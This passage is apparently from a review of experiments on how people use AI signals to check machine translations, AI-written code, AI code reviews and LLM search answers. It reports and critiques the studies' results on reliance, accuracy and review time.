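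In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested marks on text that participants could read. Participants saw English translations of French speech and could spend points to have individual sentences professionally retranslated. A language model then answered a question about the passage. It answered 70.0% of questions correctly in the group with XCOMET's marks and 64.6% in the group without. But the group with marks finished with fewer points, 38.5 against 46.9, because people often had sentences retranslated simply for being marked. The comparison is rough, with only 15 people per group, but it suggests that people may defer to marks even when they can read the marked words.

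A display with no errors marked can also mislead readers. When XCOMET found nothing, participants in the study by Ki and colleagues saw the message "AI did not detect any errors". A reader who cannot check the Spanish may well assume the translation is correct. If XCOMET has missed a critical error, the message reassures readers when they need a warning.

The paper does not separate decisions made with this message from the rest, so the message's effect is unknown. People with highlights kept 66 of their 95 mistaken approvals (69%), compared with 58% for back-translations, 53% for question tables and 47% for explanations. They reversed 16 of 83 correct refusals of unsafe translations, a rate similar to that of people with back-translations (16 of 91). The highlights seem to have left existing mistakes in place more than they created new ones. If the message included the detector's miss rate,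 readers could at least see how little it proves when the detector finds no errors.

### Physicians with quality labels or back-translations

False reassurance is easier to see in an earlier experiment by Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, first without help and then with either a back-translation (35 physicians) or a quality label (30). The label came from an automatic score for the whole sentence and had three levels: the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of the meaning, or kept only some of it.

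Confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 to 19.6 (presumably out of 100) with quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations. However, back-translations were much better at exposing dangerous errors. Bilingual physicians had rated nine translations as at least moderately risky, and two of these had the label "consistent".

Both translations rated highly risky had the middle label, "most of the meaning". In one, patients would read that surgeons had drained their knee. Among physicians, 37% of those with labels held it back, compared with 91% of those with back-translations. For the other, which gave antibiotic doses, 53% held it back with labels and 94% with back-translations. The gap was smaller for a sentence about epilepsy drugs, which had a life-threatening error and the lowest label. For that translation, 80% held it back with labels and 97% with back-translations.

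On adequate translations, physicians with back-translations did worse than those with quality labels, so they may have been more suspicious of everything. In the 2025 study, back-translation also helped participants spot bad translations, but they became better at accepting good ones too. The materials may explain the difference. The safe translations in the later study were human ones with at most a trivial change, so their back-translations probably read smoothly. Back-translations of real machine-translated medical sentences may have looked odd even when the Chinese was acceptable. Ki and colleagues did not test sentence-level quality labels, so their results do not contradict Mehandru and colleagues' finding that such labels help.

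Physicians rated their confidence in the labels at 2.6 out of 5 and in the back-translations at 1.6. When asked what they would want instead, they most often chose a yes-or-no verdict, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories relevant to medicine.

### More confidence without better translations

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) found a less favourable result for back-translation in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*. They asked 52 English speakers to write requests for web forms, such as a hotel booking, in a tool that translated them into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword their English until they were satisfied. Back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but it did not significantly change how native speakers rated the translations. The correlation between confidence and quality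 was only 0.14.

Ki and colleagues describe the earlier study's result as higher confidence without better decisions, but participants in that study did not decide whether to accept or reject translations. The researchers measured the quality of the text participants produced. A writer may see from a back-translation that something is wrong and still not know which rewording will fix it. The translations also averaged 4.2 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The two findings are therefore compatible, although the earlier one is a reason to read confidence-weighted accuracy alongside plain accuracy.

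The tool could also mark the English words that had probably led to translation errors. Users could read these words, but marking them did not improve the translations either, probably because most of the marks were misplaced. The detector's F1 for wrong words ranged from 0.14 to 0.37.

### How far the 2025 result carries

Back-translation can hide errors as well as reveal them. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as perfect English, and notes that the backward system can restore content that the forward translation lost. In *AskQE*, Ki and colleagues assume that a good system rarely does this and that, at worst, it adds errors and makes the method too cautious. The assumption is reasonable for their planted errors, since a system translating "graves" is unlikely to produce "mild". Real translation errors, such as a literal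 rendering of an idiom, are more likely to disappear in back-translation. The planted errors may therefore have favoured both back-translations and the question tables that depend on them.

Asking a person who reads the target language avoids this problem. In *Ouvia* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), Portuguese speakers answered questions about requests that a system had translated from spoken English. The share of questions they answered correctly correlated more closely with the senders' final ratings of usability (0.63) than a bilingual judge's overall score did (0.56). Senders saw both results before giving those ratings, so the study shows which evidence influenced them but can't show whether they judged correctly.

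Half of the translations in the 2025 study were unsafe, a far higher share than people would usually encounter. Mehandru and colleagues cite a finding that 2% of sentences in Google's Spanish translations of discharge instructions posed a risk of significant harm. At that rate, 1,000 sentences would include 20 unsafe ones. People who performed like the question table group would catch about 14 of those and hold back about 148 safe sentences.

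The study also covered only short, simple sentences translated from English to Spanish. Comparison may be harder with difficult texts. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people saw source texts next to AI translations. They rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but not reliably for complex literary and philosophical prose.

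No group in the 2025 study judged the translations a second time without a display, so some of the improvement may come from looking again. A second look would not explain why some displays helped more than others, but those differences are less certain than the paper's standard errors imply. The standard errors match those for 360 independent answers per display, although only 18 people gave those answers. In a rough recalculation from the paper's wider confidence intervals, which seem to treat each person as one observation, the question table's lead over error highlights is just significant (p ≈ 0.04), but its lead over explanations is not (p ≈ 0.15).

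## Programmers correcting AI-written code with marked tokens

Programmers can check AI-written code by running it, an option unavailable to people sharing a translation they can't read. If the code comes with tests, programmers learn within seconds that something is wrong. They still have to find and fix the mistake, and marking the right tokens should shorten the search. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 30 programmers at a large American technology company, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

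Each participant had ten minutes to correct each of three short Python programs. Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI offered in 2022, wrote the programs, and all three contained errors. Participants could run unit tests, which compare a program's output with the right answer for chosen inputs, as often as they liked. One program had no highlights, another had doubt highlights, and the third had error highlights from an "edit model".

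The doubt highlights marked tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694. The edit model marked a token if at least four of the six programmers who had already corrected that program changed or removed it. The researchers chose the thresholds so that both methods marked about the same amount of text, 205 characters for the doubt highlights and 203 for the edit model.

### One stray zero

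The Base 7 task asks for a function that writes a whole number in base 7. For example, 100 should become "202", because 100 = 2×49 + 0×7 + 2. Codex's program ran without errors but added an extra "0" to every result. Deleting that one character from the code was enough to pass all the unit tests. The edit model marked only that "0", while the doubt highlights fell on correct keywords.

| Task | Errors in Codex's program | Doubt highlights | Edit-model highlights |
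|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7 | An extra "0" in every result | Correct words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return" | The extra "0" |
| Most Common Word: find the most frequent word that is not on a banned list | "List" in place of "list", and a misused function, "fromkeys" | "fromkeys", but also correct code and a comment | "List" and "fromkeys" |
| Ugly Number: check whether a number has no prime factors except 2, 3 and 5 | Syntax that Python does not have, a wrong function name and a block of needless code | Some correct code, but not the most obvious errors | The obvious errors and the needless block |

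Like new variable names, words such as "class" and "return" get doubt highlights because other continuations would have worked as well. If a class, a function and a comment each had a one-third probability of beginning Codex's answer, any of them would fall below the 0.694 threshold. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found doubt highlights at the start or end of loops and other important sequences, and on comparison signs such as "<=".

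### What the marks did for speed and correctness

| | No marks | Doubt highlights | Edit-model highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Ran into the ten-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added to the program | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers worked significantly faster with the edit model's marks than with doubt highlights (p = 0.003). They were also faster than with unmarked code, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). The time limit probably made both differences look smaller, since it cut off far more people in the two slower conditions. Doubt highlights had no measurable benefit over unmarked code.

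The differences in unit tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145) and mostly reflect speed. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished in time passed every test, so scores depended on who ran out of time. The experiment therefore measures how quickly people repair code they can see is broken. It is much weaker evidence on whether marks help them notice a mistake they would otherwise have missed. It also provides no false alarm rate for whole programs, because all three were incorrect.

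Ugly Number was the exception. Among people who submitted it before the time limit, those with no marks passed all the tests, those with the edit model's marks passed half on average, and those with doubt highlights passed a third. These averages cover only the few people who finished, so they are weak evidence that marks made people stop too soon.

Some of the gain in speed may also come from the marks substituting for the error highlighting in an ordinary code editor. Most of the edit model's marks were in Ugly Number, where such an editor would have underlined much of the foreign syntax. One participant valued the marks because the editor in the experiment gave poor feedback about errors.

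When ranking the three tools, 13 people put the edit-model version first, nine chose the version without marks, and eight chose the one with doubt highlights. But participants seem to have judged the generated code more than the marks. One described the doubt-highlight version as "reasonable code and bad highlights". Participants rated even the edit model's marks as only neutral for usefulness, partly because the marks didn't show what change was needed. One programmer complained, "I do not know if I need to delete it or add something."

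### Following the marks or finding the errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether the marks changed what people edited, using a comparison like the projection in QE4PE. Programmers who could see the marks left 35.3% of the tokens marked by the edit model unchanged. Other programmers, who corrected the same programs without marks, left 53.5% of those tokens unchanged. The tokens were likely to change anyway, and the marks made this more likely.

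The table below converts token survival into the share of tokens changed. The paper does not report figures for the remaining tokens when the marks were hidden, but its averages allow an estimate.

| Highlights | Marked tokens changed: marks seen / hidden | Other tokens changed: marks seen / hidden | Ratio: marks seen / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 26% / 23% | 19% / about 20% | 1.4 / about 1.1 |
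| Edit model | 65% / 47% | 13% / about 13% | 5.0 / about 3.5 |

When the doubt highlights were hidden, programmers changed the tokens that would have been highlighted only about 1.1 times as often as the other tokens. This is close to the ratio for random marks in QE4PE, although the texts are too different for an exact comparison. The marks could hardly have helped anyone find the errors, and programmers largely ignored them.

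The edit model's marks changed behaviour, but apparently only where they fell. The Italian translators in QE4PE, by contrast, also edited much more outside the marks. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret their figures as showing that the marks kept people from editing the rest of the code, since 87.1% of unmarked tokens survived in the edit-model condition, against 79.3% of tokens in plain code. But the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. Without those, survival in plain code is also about 87%.

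### The bug outside the mark

Deleting the marked "0" made the Base 7 program pass its unit tests, but it still failed in one special case that the tests did not cover. That case was probably the input 0, for which the shortened program would return an empty string. A programmer who trusted the mark and checked nothing else would submit a faulty program.

Three of the nine people with the edit model's marks made the mistake, as did three of the ten with doubt highlights and two of the eleven without any marks. The study doesn't show that marks caused the mistake, but it can't rule out an effect either, because in groups this small one person shifts the rate by about ten percentage points. The unit tests may matter more than the marks, because in every condition they indicated that the program was finished.

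Programmers who made the mistake while using the edit model's marks submitted after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 minutes without marks and 9.05 with doubt highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance. It could equally reflect faster repair of the "0", which the marks were meant to help with.

The interviews give a better reason to worry, because several participants took unmarked code to be correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." A missing step is the worst case for such a reader because there is no token to mark. The researchers suggest margin notes where code may be missing, but they did not test them.

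### Generation probability in later models

Codex is outdated, and newer models might have more informative probabilities. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, checked this on roughly 1,360 programming problems. They collected programs from GPT-4o and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and ran them against hidden tests. For most of the failing programs, stronger models looked for the smallest repair that passed. Tokens that the repair changed counted as wrong.

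The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen sound token had a higher generation probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 61% of the time for GPT-4o, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 52% of the time for Qwen2.5-Coder, which makes the probabilities almost useless for that model.

Token highlights can also be a poor guide to whether a whole program works. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) examined the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program, which a doubt highlight would mark. On simple tasks, these tokens had slightly lower probabilities in failing programs than in working ones. On BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks that use many software libraries, two of the four models showed the reverse. For CodeLlama, the average probability of these tokens was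 0.73 in failing programs and 0.60 in working ones. A reviewer who used colour to decide which programs to distrust would have picked the wrong ones. However, the models were small, and CodeLlama solved only 75 of the 1,140 tasks.

However, *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites a study of code completion in which uncertain tokens were wrong significantly more often than others. The two findings are compatible, because uncertain tokens can be wrong more often than others and still be correct so often that a reader gains little by checking them.

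### Whether an edit model can work on new code

The edit model in the experiment was built from people's corrections of the same programs that participants then saw, an advantage no real tool could have. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a best case. The model still overestimated how much people would edit. Each marked token had survived in at most a third of the earlier corrections, but more than half of these tokens survived when new programmers worked without seeing the marks. The researchers attribute this to the small number of earlier programmers and perhaps to the time limit.

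They suggest training a general edit model on the records that coding assistants already keep of how people change suggested code. The main flaw, they note, is that these records mix repairs with stylistic changes, such as renamed variables, and omit mistakes that nobody noticed. A model trained on them would fail to mark the errors that reviewers most need help with.

Gros and Devanbu avoid this problem by using repairs that tests have confirmed. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, to predict which tokens the repair would change. The probes ranked a sound token above a wrong one 74% to 79% of the time when the training examples came from the same collections of problems as the test examples. The figure fell to between 54% and 60% when the researchers excluded tasks from real software projects from training and tested the probes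 on those tasks. Asking the model for several versions of a program and comparing them did almost as well as the probes in the main test, at 73% to 74%. This method needs no labelled repairs, but the model must generate every program several times.

Records of real use are another reason for caution about probabilities, though they do not test an edit model. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, examined 24.8 million suggestions that programmers had accepted or dismissed. Even after they adjusted the model's average token probability to match past outcomes as closely as possible, it predicted acceptance no better than assuming the average rate of 26% every time. Adjusting it separately for each programmer helped only a little. However, acceptance is a rough substitute for correctness, because programmers may dismiss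 correct code or accept faulty code.

### Later studies with programmers

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) is the later experiment most similar to this one, but it does not repeat the comparison. The researchers built a coding assistant that marks the points where the model made an important choice. In pilots, marks based on uncertainty alone covered too much of the code and overwhelmed people. The model was also often confident about popular functions that were wrong for the job. The researchers therefore used a second model to estimate how much each alternative token would change the program, and adjusted the uncertainty scores to match, which left only a handful of marks. Clicking on a mark opened a list of alternatives, each with a short explanation.

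Eighteen people, mostly students, used HiLDe for two tasks and a conventional assistant for two others. Both assistants ran on the same model, and the conventional one offered up to five complete versions of the code. The tasks left room for security mistakes, such as storing passwords with weak protection, but nobody told participants to focus on security. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe, 31% fewer than the 3.89 with the conventional assistant. They also deliberately repaired more vulnerabilities with HiLDe, which accounted for 71% of the 42 repairs the researchers counted.

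This supports the idea that selective marks can help, but it can't show how much the marks themselves contributed. The conventional assistant never offered the stronger methods of protecting passwords, and every program written with it had this weakness. Showing people those methods might have been enough, even without marks. HiLDe also slowed people down: they spent an average of 76 seconds before accepting a suggestion, compared with 36 seconds with the conventional assistant. The edit model's marks, in contrast, had made programmers faster.

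HiLDe did not help participants fix every vulnerability. In one task, the program had to refuse any file outside a permitted folder, but a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, could get around the usual check. Nobody fixed this with HiLDe, while one person did with the conventional assistant after looking up the documentation. Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with both assistants, even though their code was safer with HiLDe.

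Other recent work has not settled whether marking tokens helps programmers find errors. Koohestani and colleagues showed 153 professional developers mock-ups of two designs for reliability signals. About half preferred coloured lines in newly generated code and 11.5% rejected both designs. The median usefulness rating was only 3 out of 5, and nobody used the signals on real code. Fard's (2026) *TokenScope*, a tool for inspecting generated code, links token uncertainty to the structure of the program. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly.

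Developers may also need signals about larger pieces of code. The five developers Koohestani and colleagues interviewed wanted marks on several lines at once, and participants in the experiment with Codex had asked for marks on whole lines or blocks. In *Trust-calibrated code review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) propose risk and confidence signals for AI-written changes that span many files, where a reviewer must first decide which parts to read.

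## Code reviewers given an AI's comments before they start

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the shared program. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the colleague revises the change until the reviewer approves it. Comments from an AI are similar to the token marks in the Codex experiment, except that each comment covers one or more whole lines and includes a written reason.

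*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested AI review comments with 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. The developers reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version, and the researchers planted 48 defects across the twelve versions. About 70% of the defects, such as duplicated code or outdated documentation, made the code harder to maintain. The rest made the program behave incorrectly.

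The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- Reviewers in the first condition worked without help.
- In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, which appeared in the code editor as comments they could keep, change or delete.
- In the third, they started from a "complete" review that pointed out every planted defect and nothing else. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and told participants that it was automatic, to imitate a future tool that misses nothing.

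| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time in minutes (average / median) | 42 / 37 | 56 / 42 | 57 / 50 |
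| Confidence in the final review (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported significantly more issues than those who worked unaided (p = 0.011), but they did not find more of the planted defects. Those given a complete review, which listed every planted defect, unsurprisingly found significantly more of them. Differences in time and confidence were not significant.

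The experiment was small, as the researchers acknowledge. Their statistical model estimates that GPT-4's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted defect, but the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anything from roughly halving those odds to roughly doubling them.

### More issues, but mostly minor ones

Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 to 3. The planted defects averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6. The planted defects were significantly more severe than the extra issues. Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's review helped people report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones.

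The label "high-severity" overstates a set of defects that mostly affected maintenance, and the two raters agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, in one striking example, GPT-4 missed that a number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16. In another, it suggested explanatory comments for code that was already fairly clear.

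Reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, on average. The researchers did not plant false comments or have anyone independently check which issues deserved to stay, so this figure could reflect good judgement or over-reliance.

### Whether people stopped searching

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted defects on average, and unaided reviewers found about half. If reviewers given GPT-4's reviews had kept that 42% and found half of the remaining defects, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only 50%, which means they found roughly one in seven of the defects GPT-4 missed. This calculation mixes averages with medians, and GPT-4 may have missed the harder defects, but the shortfall suggests that people searched less when they started with a review.

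Tufano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the lines that people commented on. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in every condition, but unaided reviewers differed more in which lines they commented on. Together they commented on 484 different lines, compared with 407 for people with the complete review and 371 for people with GPT-4's. On the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments raised three such issues.

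These counts probably exaggerate the effect on attention. People who receive the same review and keep most of its comments will comment on many of the same lines, even if they read everything else carefully. The counts still matter for a team, because a second reviewer adds less when both start from the same comments.

The researchers recommend showing an automatic review only after the human reviewer has finished. They did not test that order, but a later study gives it some support. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) looked at 447 improvements that human reviewers had suggested for open-source projects. ChatGPT reviewed the same changes and raised only 10% of these improvements, but about 40% of the many other issues it raised were meaningful. When a person and a model notice such different things, they are most useful together if neither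 narrows what the other looks for.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably find more of the planted defects. Controlled research has advanced more slowly than the models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, still cites the 2024 experiment as a reason not to trust generated reviews too much. The results for the complete review suggest that people would report what a better model found but might not save any time. Reviewers with the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their own.

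### Priming and the defects nobody has flagged

Priming means that something a person has just seen makes related things come to mind more easily. When a reviewer looks for bugs the AI didn't flag, a comment about one kind of bug might therefore help them find others of that kind or draw their attention away from different kinds.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested both possibilities with 85 developers. Each developer reviewed one of two code changes, each with two bugs of one kind and one of another. 43 developers saw a comment on one bug of the pair, supposedly from a human colleague, not an AI, and 42 saw no comment. The researchers then checked who found the two bugs the comment didn't mention.

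| Unflagged bug | Found with the comment | Found without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1, same kind as the flagged bug (missing value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | < 0.001 |
| Change 1, different kind (wrong result) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.275 |
| Change 2, same kind as the flagged bug (wrong result) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 0.344 |
| Change 2, different kind (missing value) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.73 |

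The comment made a clear difference for only one bug. In Change 1, the program would crash if another part of the code passed it an empty value. Reviewers seldom check for this because they assume the other code already has, and the comment reminded them to look. The paper reports that they were 12 times more likely to find the bug, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found it was about five times as high with the comment as without it.

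Spadini and colleagues found that reviewers who saw an existing comment were not significantly worse at finding bugs of a different kind than the one in the comment. They concluded that existing comments act as reminders and do not distract. The evidence that comments do not distract is weaker. Across both code changes, 63% of reviewers with a comment found the bug of the other kind, compared with 71% of those without one. With so few participants, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 28 percentage points to a rise of about 11.

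This result is compatible with the 2024 experiment. Spadini's participants saw a single comment and were told to continue the review and find as many bugs as possible. GPT-4's review listed about nine issues, so it may have seemed complete. Neither experiment found that comments significantly reduced the number of planted defects people caught, but the 2024 data suggest that people gain the AI's findings and make fewer of their own.

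### Patches that reviewers felt they had to check

Meta has tested a related tool on working engineers. When a human reviewer comments on a code change, an AI drafts a patch, a small edit to the code that would resolve the comment. The engineer who wrote the change can accept the patch. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials that compared GPT-4o's patches with no patches, to check that the tool did not slow reviews down.

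In the first trial, from October 17 to November 21, 2024, both authors and reviewers saw the patches. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review (p = 0.029). Reviewers also spent 6.7% more time looking at each change, according to the paper's results table, though its text gives 5.5% for this measure too. Total time from publishing a change to closing it rose by 3.0%, which was not significant (p = 0.095). Engineers said they felt obliged to check the patches before approving a change. Reviews took longer when more patches were shown, even if nobody accepted or rejected them.

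Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, and left them visible to authors. In the second trial, which began on November 22, the three measures rose by only 0.42%, 1.24% and 0.26%, and none of the increases was significant. Authors applied patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% in the first trial.

Each trial compared one way of displaying patches with showing none, so Meta never tested the open and collapsed displays against each other in the same weeks. Still, given the near-zero differences, collapsing the patches probably removed most of the delay. Maddila and colleagues measured time and not defects, so their results don't show whether the extra time spent checking stopped some bad patches or was wasted.

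*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed changes in which developers acted on many automatic comments, but changes took longer to close on average.

### Ranking the parts of a change that need a person

By 2026, AI agents were producing more code at Meta than reviewers could read closely. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlight, a system that picks out the few regions of a change that most need human attention.

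They first compared what people and Meta's existing AI reviewer commented on. Among human comments that led to a code change, 44% concerned correctness, 19% security and 7% best practices. For the AI reviewer, the figures were 26%, 2% and 31%. This pattern resembles the 2024 experiment, in which most of what GPT-4 added was minor.

Spotlight uses a language model twice. The first pass proposes regions that may have a problem. The second checks whether each claim is correct, whether it fits the purpose of the change, and whether a senior engineer would accept the comment, among other criteria. Spotlight then ranks the regions that pass by severity and shows the top few, each with a category and a reason.

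Meta tested Spotlight's accuracy by comparing its findings with past human comments, and did not measure what people found with it. Human reviewers had raised at least one problem in 208 of the benchmark's 298 changes. In 9.8% of those 208 changes, at least one of Spotlight's top five findings matched a known problem, compared with 3.0% for the older AI reviewer. Spotlight would have pointed a reviewer to only about one in ten of the known problems (9.7% recall).

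The benchmark cannot show whether Spotlight would help people find defects they now miss. If every past reviewer overlooked a defect, it is not among the known problems, so finding it does not count in Spotlight's favor.

Spotlight also had to classify changes by whether they needed a comment. It commented on 58% of the changes with known problems, compared with 24% for the older tool. Maddila and colleagues attribute this to Spotlight being better at telling good changes from bad ones. However, if their overall score is the share of changes classified correctly, it implies that Spotlight also commented on about 38% of the clean changes, compared with about 5% for the older tool. In that case, at least part of the improvement comes from commenting more readily.

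Engineers used Spotlight in an early-access programme in spring 2026, alongside summaries of what each change was meant to do and scores for how far the code had drifted from that purpose. Meta tracked approval of the summaries, changes in the drift scores and how many people used the system. It did not compare the defects people found with and without Spotlight.

The programme also let authors vouch for their own change and skip the usual review by a colleague if drift was low and Spotlight marked nothing. This resembles the assumption some programmers made in the Codex experiment, that unmarked code was fine. On the benchmark, Spotlight had marked nothing in 42% of the changes with known problems. Meta has so far traced no defects to self-reviewed changes, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Teams opted in and only some changes qualified, so neither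 the defect count nor the revert rate isolates the effect of the new process.

### Fewer human comments per line

Reviewers outside Meta also have more code to review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026, and counted the reviews and comments each change received within eight weeks of submission.

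People reviewed about 78% of merged changes with no detected AI use in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. But their comments on the changes they reviewed fell from 3.96 per thousand lines to 1.82. In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of changes with detected AI use, and those changes received 1.44 comments per thousand lines.

The sharpest drop was among 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of those changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in repositories that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so repositories that entered the data later account for much of the drop.

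Larger changes explain much of the fall in comments per line. Based on the published totals, the average reviewed change with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while its average number of comments fell from 1.45 to 1.10. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers may have little reason to discuss.

These trends cannot show that AI made reviewers less careful. Reviewers may be overloaded, but they may also comment less because an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious points, because the code is cleaner, or because they discuss it elsewhere. The comparison between AI-written and other code is also imprecise. Many coding tools leave no trace, so some of the "other" code is surely AI-written. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling comment rate as a reason to look more closely at a project, not as proof that its developers understand less. Finding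 the cause would require a randomized trial like Meta's that also counted the defects reviewers let through.

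## Confidence colours in answers to factual questions

A person who asks an AI a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't check the reply just by reading it closely. They can believe it, ask again or look it up elsewhere. Highlights that mark doubt might help them decide which replies to check. Two experiments tested this with colours based on generation probabilities. In one, people who saw the colours made far fewer wrong choices when the model erred. In the other, people who saw the colours became more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

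### Red and green numbers in a car search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. In each task, participants had to pick which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. They looked up the measurements with a search tool built on a language model, which replied in ordinary sentences and gave no links.

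Their first experiment, without colours, compared this AI tool with a conventional search engine. The AI tool cut the average time per task from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and its users did as well as search engine users on four easy comparisons. The fifth comparison involved a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that task, 93% of search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of AI tool users. Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 30 asked only one question, and all 30 were right when the reply was right and wrong when it was wrong. The two groups still rated their results as equally reliable.

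In the second experiment, 120 people were split into three groups and used the AI tool. One group saw plain text. Another saw each measurement in red if GPT-3 had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. The third group saw only the red marks. For a number such as 47.2, the researchers used only the probability of the token "47". The model was mostly right on the first two comparisons and often wrong on the third.

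| Display | Correct choices, third comparison | Queries, third comparison | Rated reliability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colours | 26% | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Both coloured displays improved accuracy significantly (p < 0.01 for red and green, p = 0.02 for red only). However, people had only two vehicles to choose from, so guessing would give 50%. They could have reached 53% or 58% by distrusting the reply and guessing.

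Their queries suggest that many of them checked instead. In the group without colours, 19 people began both the second and third comparisons by asking the tool for the whole comparison. All 19 chose correctly in the second and wrongly in the third, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question. In the coloured groups, 24 people began the second comparison this way and five followed up (21%), while 31 began the third this way and 15 followed up (48%). The colours therefore increased checking mainly where the reply was likely to be wrong.

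### How the setup favoured the colours

The researchers arranged for the errors to coincide with low confidence. Hidden instructions gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first in the third comparison. The model mostly repeated these measurements with high probability. When it didn't have them, it often produced a wrong number with low probability, and that number appeared in red.

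The same arrangement made checking easy, because anyone who asked a second question in the third comparison was likely to get the true measurements. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake. The 4Runner error could well be one that a model would repeat, since the figure for raised seats is a real measurement of the same car and a model might give it with high probability. The experiment gives little evidence about what people do when a wrong number appears in green.

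It does show how people respond to an accurate warning they can act on within seconds. More than four in ten still chose the wrong vehicle.

### Coloured words in medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 participants to answer eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine with the help of answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of those answers were wrong, and the researchers did not select answers whose uncertainty scores happened to match the errors. Participants could open the sources listed under each answer or search the web.

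One group saw the red word highlights introduced earlier, which are based on token probabilities. A second group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. A third saw one score for the whole answer, and a fourth saw no scores. For the diagram and the whole-answer score, the researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty as a percentage and did not use token probabilities.

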